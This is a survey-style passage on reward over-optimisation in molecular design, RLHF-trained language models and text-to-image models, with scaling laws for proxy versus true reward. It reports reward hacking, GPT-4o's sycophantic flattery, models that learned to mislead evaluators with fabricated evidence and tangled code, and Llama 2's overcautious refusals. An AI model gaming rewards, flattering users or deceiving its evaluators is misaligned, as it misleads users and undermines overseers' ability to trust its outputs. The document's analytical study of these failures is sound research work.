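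No choice of δ makes the box match this shell. In 128 dimensions, a box needs a δ of about 3.5 to contain 95% of codes drawn from the prior, but a point chosen uniformly from that box typically lies 23 units from the origin, twice as far out as the shell. Reducing δ to 1.73 puts the typical point at the right distance, but the box then contains only about one in 70,000 codes drawn from the prior. The training data are even more concentrated. Moss and colleagues encoded 5,000 training molecules with a 128-dimensional VAE and found 95% of them in a shell only 0.06 units thick.

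A search for the single most probable code with a desirable property has the opposite problem. Alperstein and colleagues point out that the prior's density pulls the search towards the origin, where there are almost no training codes. They keep the search on a sphere of radius √(n − 1) for n dimensions and optimise only the direction. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues had already interpolated between two molecules along an arc instead of a straight line for the same reason.

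### Sampling instead of climbing

COWBOYS, the method of Moss and colleagues, does away with the search region altogether. It draws codes from the VAE's prior, conditioned on the decoded molecule beating the best score so far:

p(z | beats the best score) ∝ P(score of the decoded molecule > best so far) × p(z).

A Gaussian process gives the probability of beating the record. COWBOYS fits this model to the molecules themselves rather than to their codes, because two neighbouring codes can decode to quite different molecules. It compares molecules by counts of their chemical substructures. It always uses the most likely decoding of a code, because otherwise one code could give several molecules with different scores.

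A simple version would draw many codes from the prior, decode them, and keep each with a probability equal to its chance of beating the record. Suppose that 90% of the codes decode to a familiar family of molecules, each with a 1% chance of beating the record, and 10% decode to another family, each with a 20% chance. The products are 0.009 and 0.02, so about 69% of the codes kept come from the second family. A region far outside the shell might have a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰. Even if the model assigns its molecules a 100% chance of beating the record, the product is only 10⁻²⁰. The product stays this small because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a linear predictor's score can exceed any fixed penalty if the search goes far enough out. Conditioning therefore anchors the search to a reference distribution, in this case the prior.

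As the record rises, simple rejection becomes too slow. COWBOYS therefore starts from the code of the best molecule so far and moves in small random steps,

new code = √(1 − β²) × old code + β × fresh standard normal noise,

and is more likely to accept a step that improves the chance of a record. Since (1 − β²) + β² = 1, a code drawn from the prior still follows the prior after such a step, and the chain tends to stay in the shell.

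Moss and colleagues compared COWBOYS with seven other methods on 25 molecular design tasks, allowing each method 300 evaluations after ten starting molecules. COWBOYS had the best average score on 19 tasks. On six harder benchmarks, it also did better than most methods that retrain the VAE during the search, and only one, InvBO, sometimes matched it. Replacing its model of molecules with a model of codes made the results worse, so sampling from the prior does not account for all of the gain. Its main limit is that exact Gaussian processes need too much computation for searches with tens of thousands of evaluations.

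One of the tasks COWBOYS lost was maximising plain logP, where it averaged 10.7 against 19.5 for a rival that searched along random lines. A method tied to the prior should probably score lower here, since the molecules with the highest logP are unlike those in the training data. The other results are less informative about over-optimisation, because the benchmarks record the highest score each method found, with no separate test of quality. They mainly show that COWBOYS raises the proxy efficiently.

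Vu, Lähdesmäki and Martinelli (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*, keep the latent-space search but guide it with a model pretrained on many artificial prediction tasks. They note that successful methods rely on staying near good observations or on adapting the VAE as the search proceeds. Across eight molecular tasks, their method had the best average rank of the eight methods compared, at 2.64, against 5.86 for ordinary latent-space optimisation and 6.25 for random search. The comparison did not include COWBOYS.

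### Exploited scores in molecular design

Generators without a latent space exploit flawed scores too. Many drug designers use docking, in which a program estimates how well a molecule binds to a pocket in a protein. According to the perspective *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025), a generator can inflate the docking score by adding long, flexible carbon chains that make more contacts with the protein. The resulting molecules pass through membranes less easily and are harder to make.

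Guo and Schwaller (2024), in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, deliberately produced the effect. They trained Saturn, a language model that writes molecules, by reinforcement learning on the docking score alone. With 10,000 evaluations, it roughly matched the best docking scores of four earlier methods that had used up to 400,000. But its top molecules were heavy and oily, with low QED. They ran this experiment only once, as a demonstration, but the earlier methods had a similar problem: the average QED of their high-scoring molecules was between 0.22 and 0.45, compared with 0.73 for the ZINC molecules.

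The remedy in that paper was to add the missing requirements to the reward. One version combined docking with QED, SA and a check that a planning program could find a route for synthesising the molecule from purchasable ingredients. Average QED rose to 0.70, and the program found a route for 91% of the strong binders. But in 1,000 evaluations Saturn found about four distinct strong binders, compared with 49 when the reward included only docking and the synthesis check. The higher QED is also not independent evidence of better drugs, because QED had become part of the proxy.

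A weak score does less damage if it only ranks molecules that a generator has already produced. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) says this of docking and other target-based scores, and warns that they can stop reflecting the goal under strong optimisation.

When the score comes from a trained predictor, the search can be restricted to molecules similar to those in the predictor's training data. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) did this with three predictors, for activity against EGFR (a protein that cancer drugs target), metabolic stability and membrane permeability. Each predictor had its own training set and similarity threshold. A molecule that fell below any threshold received a reward of zero, while the others received a combined score for the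 three properties. Strict thresholds may leave no molecule that satisfies all of them, and loose ones let the predictors extrapolate, so the method, DyRAMO, ran the whole design process repeatedly to find a good combination of thresholds.

Without the thresholds, the predicted properties improved while the molecules became very different from any known EGFR drug. With the thresholds, the generator produced molecules with high predicted activity that contained a substructure typical of existing EGFR drugs. It also rediscovered an approved drug, gefitinib, after Yoshizawa and colleagues had removed the approved drugs from the predictors' training data. The rediscovery is encouraging, although this kind of test favours a method that stays close to known chemistry. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to reliability, because a small structural change sometimes alters a molecule's activity drastically.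 With 13 properties instead of three, most of the thresholds had to be low.

*Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (2024) corrects the predictor during the search, using expert feedback on generated molecules that the predictor scores highly. One of the paper's tasks also avoids the usual flaw of penalised logP by aiming for a desired interval rather than the highest possible value.

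Current docking benchmarks include some of these precautions. *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) compared four generators on 25 tasks that count only molecules with acceptable QED and SA scores. The researchers inspected samples by hand and found no unrealistic structures, but inspection cannot establish that a realistic-looking molecule binds to the protein. The docking program can also give the same molecule different scores on repeated runs, so a search that keeps the highest score may partly be selecting for favourable errors. For the tasks that compare binding to two pockets, the researchers therefore used three longer docking runs per molecule. They acknowledge that generators may still be exploiting the program and suggest replacing it with more advanced simulations.

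## What over-optimised text and image models produce

Over-optimised text and image models produce outputs that score well on the proxy but that people find worse, although the outputs sometimes fool human judges.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF with a KL penalty to train language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning.

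The team then tested how hard they could optimise against the reward model. They trained policies against an earlier version of it with a range of KL penalties, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually human preference fell as the predicted preference rose. This is direct evidence of over-optimisation because people judged the summaries. Later experiments used a gold reward model to measure this relationship in more detail.

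For policies trained on this reward model, the KL divergence from the supervised model rose from 3.8 to 19.0 nats when the penalty's weight β was lowered from 0.10 to 0.05. The paper also includes summaries from a policy at about 250 nats. If a summary uses all 48 tokens, that is 5.2 nats per token, so the policy typically gives each token it writes about 180 times the probability that the supervised model gives it.

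One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. Its over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with an obscene demand for a change of policy. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a dispute over rent and a girlfriend's former partner all include the phrases "negatively effecting" and "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

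Other models have produced cruder nonsense. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert gives the example of a model that keeps repeating the word "Javascript", and explains that rare tokens can earn high scores because of quirks in the reward model's training.

### Length as a cheap source of reward

The over-optimised summaries were also long, and the team's reward models favoured length. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4%.

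In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward from RLHF comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). They grouped the answers into 20-token length bins and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. A shift to longer bins cannot explain an improvement within a bin.

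They also trained policies on a reward that took no account of content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The reward is 1 at the target and 0.5 at half the target.

| Data | Average tokens before and after standard RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over the starting model, standard RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
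|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is rough because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length bins. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

The win rates come from language models that imitate human judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may also favour long answers. But such a bias cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. When trained without the KL penalty, it averaged 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive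 padding, which the starting model would rarely produce, and so leads the policy to lengthen its answers with more description.

The win rates rose with the reward, so these results do not meet the strict definition of over-optimisation. They show, however, that a rising reward can be very weak evidence that the content has improved. The team tried several remedies for the length bias, but none worked in every setting.

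Length later distorted public rankings of chatbots. Lambert recounts that in 2024 researchers reported a model with 7 billion parameters beating GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers. The model did not match that result in real use, and the maintainers of AlpacaEval and another test, WildBench, added corrections for length. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. Meta had entered a special version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and the version it released ranked far lower. However, users often find longer answers more thorough and helpful, so developers cannot treat all added length as a fault.

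### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert cites an exchange in which a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version of the model the next day.

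OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

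Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattering answers can please users at first but serve them badly over time, and neither the reward signal nor the trial measured this longer-term effect.

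People have also blamed excessive RLHF for failures that had other causes. In 2023, Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Lambert attributes such refusals largely to developers' caution at the time. If developers choose training data that favours refusing anything that sounds violent, a model that refuses such requests has learned what they taught it, and a more accurate reward model would not help.

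### When the judges are the ones deceived

Readers could see the errors in the garbled Reddit summaries. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied tasks in which errors are harder to spot. They compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with known correct answers, before and after RLHF.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The team trained it against two reward models, one built from human judgements of similar arguments and a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote Python programs. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study,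 people had judged programs in much the same way, using an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
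|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were hardly more correct, but people approved of them more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged correctness less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

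The trained question-answering model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers, with more convincing fabricated evidence. The original model's arguments sometimes began in favour of one answer and ended in favour of the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

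Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading outputs. The study used small models and evaluators under time pressure. More time would presumably have helped the evaluators, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people without a time limit.

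Correctness did not fall, so this is not over-optimisation in the strict sense either. But it is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use human preference as the true score. If the labellers in the summarisation experiment had been as easy to mislead, they might have preferred the model's summaries more and more often while the summaries got worse.

### How a diffusion model learns from a reward

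A diffusion model makes an image from random noise by removing some of the noise at each of, say, 50 steps. At step t, a network takes the noisy image x_t and the prompt c and outputs the mean of a normal distribution. The model then draws a slightly cleaner image, x_(t−1), at random from that distribution. The finished image is x_0.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each step as a decision and reward only the finished image. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), moves the network's parameters in the direction

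average of [ r(x_0, c) × Σ ∇ log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) ],

where r is the reward, the sum runs over the steps, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. In practice they first subtract the prompt's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. Steps that led to better images than usual for that prompt then become more probable, and steps that led to worse ones become less so. The probability of a whole image is too hard to compute, but the probability of each step comes from a known normal distribution.

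DDPO needs only the reward's value. If the reward is a neural network, it also has a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), which passes this gradient back through the denoising steps to the model's parameters. DRaFT raised scores from an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO did.

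### Noise, lettering and near-identical animals

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, on several rewards. One reward increased with the size of the compressed image file. Fine detail is hard to compress, so the model added sharp edges and speckle, and eventually produced pure noise. These images are much like the white blobs produced by the search for thick 3s.

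Another reward measured how closely a vision-language model's description of each picture matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the image model began to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image has the lettering "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

The paper's main results show less of this because the team hand-picked the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate. They measured over-optimisation in one comparison, training on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and checking the results with the aesthetic predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward evaluations, though the team did not consider the drop severe.

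Clark and colleagues trained an image model on the aesthetic score, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical, which the researchers took as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that collapse follows from maximising an average reward, whatever the reward is. Suppose one picture of a wolf scores 7.0 and another 6.9. A model that produces them equally often averages 6.95, while one that always produces the first averages 7.0. Maximising the average therefore favours the model with no variety, even if the score ranks every picture correctly. The two views are compatible if scoring each picture separately counts as a deficiency in the reward, because variety is a property of a set of pictures.

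### Image studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies usually check a second score besides the one they optimise, and many also measure variety. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), for example, optimises the aesthetic score and uses two other models to check whether the images still match the prompt and people's preferences. It measures variety with LPIPS, which calculates how different two images are from the features that a vision network extracts from them. The paper reports the average distance between all images and the average between images for the same prompt. Reporting both is useful because if a model draws every wolf the same way and every duck the same way, the distance within each prompt is zero, but the overall average can stay high because wolves still differ from ducks. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) uses a similar measure, DreamSim.

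Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the effects of different rewards on Janus-Pro, a model that generates images piece by piece, as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. When the reward was HPS, a predictor of human preference, the pictures became vivid and then over-saturated, and they matched their prompts less well. After about 1,200 training steps, the model's scores began to collapse. When the reward came from an object detector or from a model that checks the picture against the prompt, the scenes became simpler and centred on the requested objects, and the aesthetic and preference scores fell.

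Every reward also led to malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with a well-formed and a malformed image for the same prompt. HPS scored the well-formed image higher in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 84, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143. Training on these rewards therefore does little to discourage such defects.

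Despite these defects, all the trained models scored higher than the original model for realism, consistency with the prompt and aesthetics on a separate benchmark, WISE. The model trained on HPS, for example, scored 0.45 for realism, against 0.36 for the original. The study is therefore stronger evidence of particular defects than of a fall in overall quality.

Other studies report similar effects. *Reward Score Matching* used GenEval as the reward, which checks for the requested objects with a detector. A score for how well images matched their prompts rose, but PickScore, which predicts human preference, fell modestly late in training. The paper attributes this to GenEval favouring simple, unambiguous images, which is consistent with the simplified scenes that Hong and colleagues saw. In *GARDO* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning increased a reward for legible lettering but reduced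 image quality. *Explore or Converge* (2026) describes repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns in pictures of animals, and attributes them to applying the same reward to every denoising step.

A direct reward for variety is another proxy, because the distance between two images does not measure the quality of either. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) adds a bonus for differences between the images in a group, and warns that a model may optimise for the bonus at the expense of the task.

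### Three symptoms

Nonsense that scores well, such as the garbled summaries and the images of pure noise, is the easiest symptom to detect, because anyone who looks at a few outputs will notice it. The summaries came from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from its reference distribution, compared with 14 to 18 nats for the final policies of Stiennon and colleagues, which people liked.

Over-optimisation is harder to recognise when the output is fluent but exaggerates some feature. Long answers, praise and bright colours are welcome in moderation, and each output may look fine by itself. Wang and colleagues argue that such easily measured traits survive when a reward model reduces many criteria to one number, and that models then amplify these traits because this is easier than doing the task better. This can happen even when the model stays close to the reference distribution. When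 Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight of the KL penalty, WebGPT answers still grew from 100 to 120 tokens. Detecting the problem requires comparing outputs with those of the original model or using a measure that was not part of training. Human approval may not be enough, as the GPT-4o release and the misled evaluators show.

A developer has to compare many outputs for the same prompt to detect a loss of variety, because each output may be excellent on its own. The KL divergence from the reference model may be small even when most of the variety is gone. If the reference model produces a thousand kinds of picture equally often, and training leaves only one kind, with the distribution of pictures within it unchanged, the divergence is log 1000, or 6.9 nats. That is about half the divergence of the summarisation policies that people liked.

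The symptoms can also occur together. The over-optimised Reddit summaries were garbled and too long, and they repeated the same few phrases whatever the post was about.

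## How the true score rises and then falls: the measurements

Stiennon and colleagues used human labellers to detect over-optimisation. Finding where the true score peaks and what moves the peak takes far more measurements, so most of what researchers know about the curve comes from experiments with a gold reward model.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues borrowed their set-up from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The starting policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. This gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They trained the proxy reward models on 90,000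 and kept the rest for testing.

The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team left out two even smaller ones that did little better than chance. They optimised against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and, separately, with PPO reinforcement learning, recording both the proxy score and the gold score as optimisation proceeded. PPO had no KL penalty except in one set of runs. The team normalised the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and the standard deviation was one.

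With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. These curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, and single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten samples, with a gold score of 0.48. From a thousand samples it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

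### How far best-of-n moves the policy

To put both methods on one axis, the team measured the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they did not have to estimate it, because the formula log n − (n − 1)/n follows from the ranks of the responses. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's responses that score lower on the proxy. A randomly drawn response has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of n has a rank above u only if at least one of the n draws does, and its density works out as n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average log of this density ratio:

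KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n responses. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 raises the result only from 5.91 to 10.00 nats.

The derivation assumes that no response is sampled twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Suppose a model gives only two responses, each half the time. Best-of-n then returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and its divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, although the formula grows without limit. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and no response likelier than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Answers of a paragraph or more should usually be this improbable, but one-word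 answers often are not. Mroueh proved the same upper bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), in a way that also covers continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models.

### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

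reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy. This β is a fitted coefficient, separate from the KL penalty weight. Broadly, α sets how fast the score climbs and β how soon it starts to fall.

For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

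For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The score returns to its starting value when d is e times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, so the decline is more drawn out.

The table uses invented coefficients for illustration, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.7 and β = 0.3 for reinforcement learning.

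| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 0.09 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. Its true score falls to 0.95 at 1,000 samples and 0.66 at 60,000, and it loses its whole gain at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning peaks at 14.4 nats with a score of 1.14 and loses its whole gain at about 106 nats, which training can easily reach.

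The best-of-n law is better supported than the law for reinforcement learning. The team settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. They chose the reinforcement learning law after trying several forms, and it cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Variants with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which eventually grow roughly in proportion to d, though a straight line does not predict them well.

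### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak because β appears inside an exponential in the formula for it. In the illustrative case, cutting β from 0.3 to 0.25 with α unchanged moves the peak from 14.4 to 36.6 nats and raises its height from 1.14 to 1.51.

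Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. On the test comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, training on them four times gave 0.684, and training once on 8,000 gave 0.655. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and the amount of data they were trained on.

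Policy size mattered less than one might expect, given that a more capable policy could find the proxy's errors sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that models able to manipulate their reward model deliberately might not follow these laws.

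The KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. In a separate set of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the team varied the penalty's weight and plotted gold score against divergence. The runs all fell on the same curve. A heavier penalty made a run settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping it early would have done. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

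The team acknowledge that this result may depend on the details of training. Even without an explicit penalty, PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, which also slows its drift from the starting point. The team could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

### Why KL divergence does not compare methods

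The true score took far more KL divergence to peak, and then to fall, with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n only picks among responses sampled from the starting policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each step builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimised. A policy can move a long way in directions that have nothing to do with the reward. If it learned to open every answer with some rare but harmless phrase, its KL divergence would jump, but its answers would be as good as before. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. So a developer can't use the fact that best-of-n peaks at 4 nats to decide where to stop a PPO run.

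Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match the early gains of best-of-n, but its gold score peaked higher.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The method relies on a known solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which the best policy's probability for a response y is proportional to

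π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference distribution, r is the reward and β is now the weight of the KL penalty. Rearranged, this gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a loss that contains only the policy's probabilities. Training then makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones, and the policy doubles as its own implicit reward model.

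Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether over-optimisation still occurs when there is no separate proxy to exploit. They studied DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β to produce different amounts of KL divergence. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

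With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a light penalty often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so even a single pass through the data is not necessarily safe.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less and, with IPO, little or not at all. This probably doesn't conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because in these methods a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models did help in the earlier experiment.

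Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning law to their win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. Their data support a smooth rise and fall in win rate as d increases, but do not favour either law.

The decline has a different cause here, since training never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar responses. The loss depends only on the responses in the comparisons, so it doesn't constrain how the policy divides probability among other responses. Suppose the reference gives responses A and B equal probability, and one labeller prefers A while another prefers B. The loss is then lowest when the policy also gives A and B equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves this, but so does one that gives each 5% and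 puts the remaining 90% on a response C that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task built to resemble text generation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The usual training statistics did not predict the fall in win rate. Among models of a given size, the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly had no discernible relation to the win rate. The win rate still rose and then fell after correcting for length, so the models were exploiting something besides a preference for long summaries.

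### How the attainable gain depends on data

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no law for it. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest gain in true score that a policy can achieve grows as

√(min(log M, K)).

Their model treats each possible response as having a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, and the reference policy chooses among the admissible ones without regard to their scores. Under these assumptions no policy can gain more than

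σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof limits the gain in two separate ways. One half uses a standard inequality: for any function f, its average under a distribution P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the log of the average of exp(f) under Q. Take P to be the trained policy, Q the reference, and f a positive number t times the amount by which the chosen response's score exceeds the mean. Under the reference that excess is normal, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2, and

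gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With K = 2 nats, the true score can therefore rise by at most two standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes at least 8 nats.

The other half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot do better than the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws, whose average is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). If p is 1% and M is 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6, and any KL budget above 7.6 nats is wasted. The researchers also show that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound.

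The σ√(2K) bound explains the early part of the best-of-n law, where the gold score grows in proportion to d. It is another reason to distrust the reinforcement-learning law near the start, where an infinite slope would break the bound.

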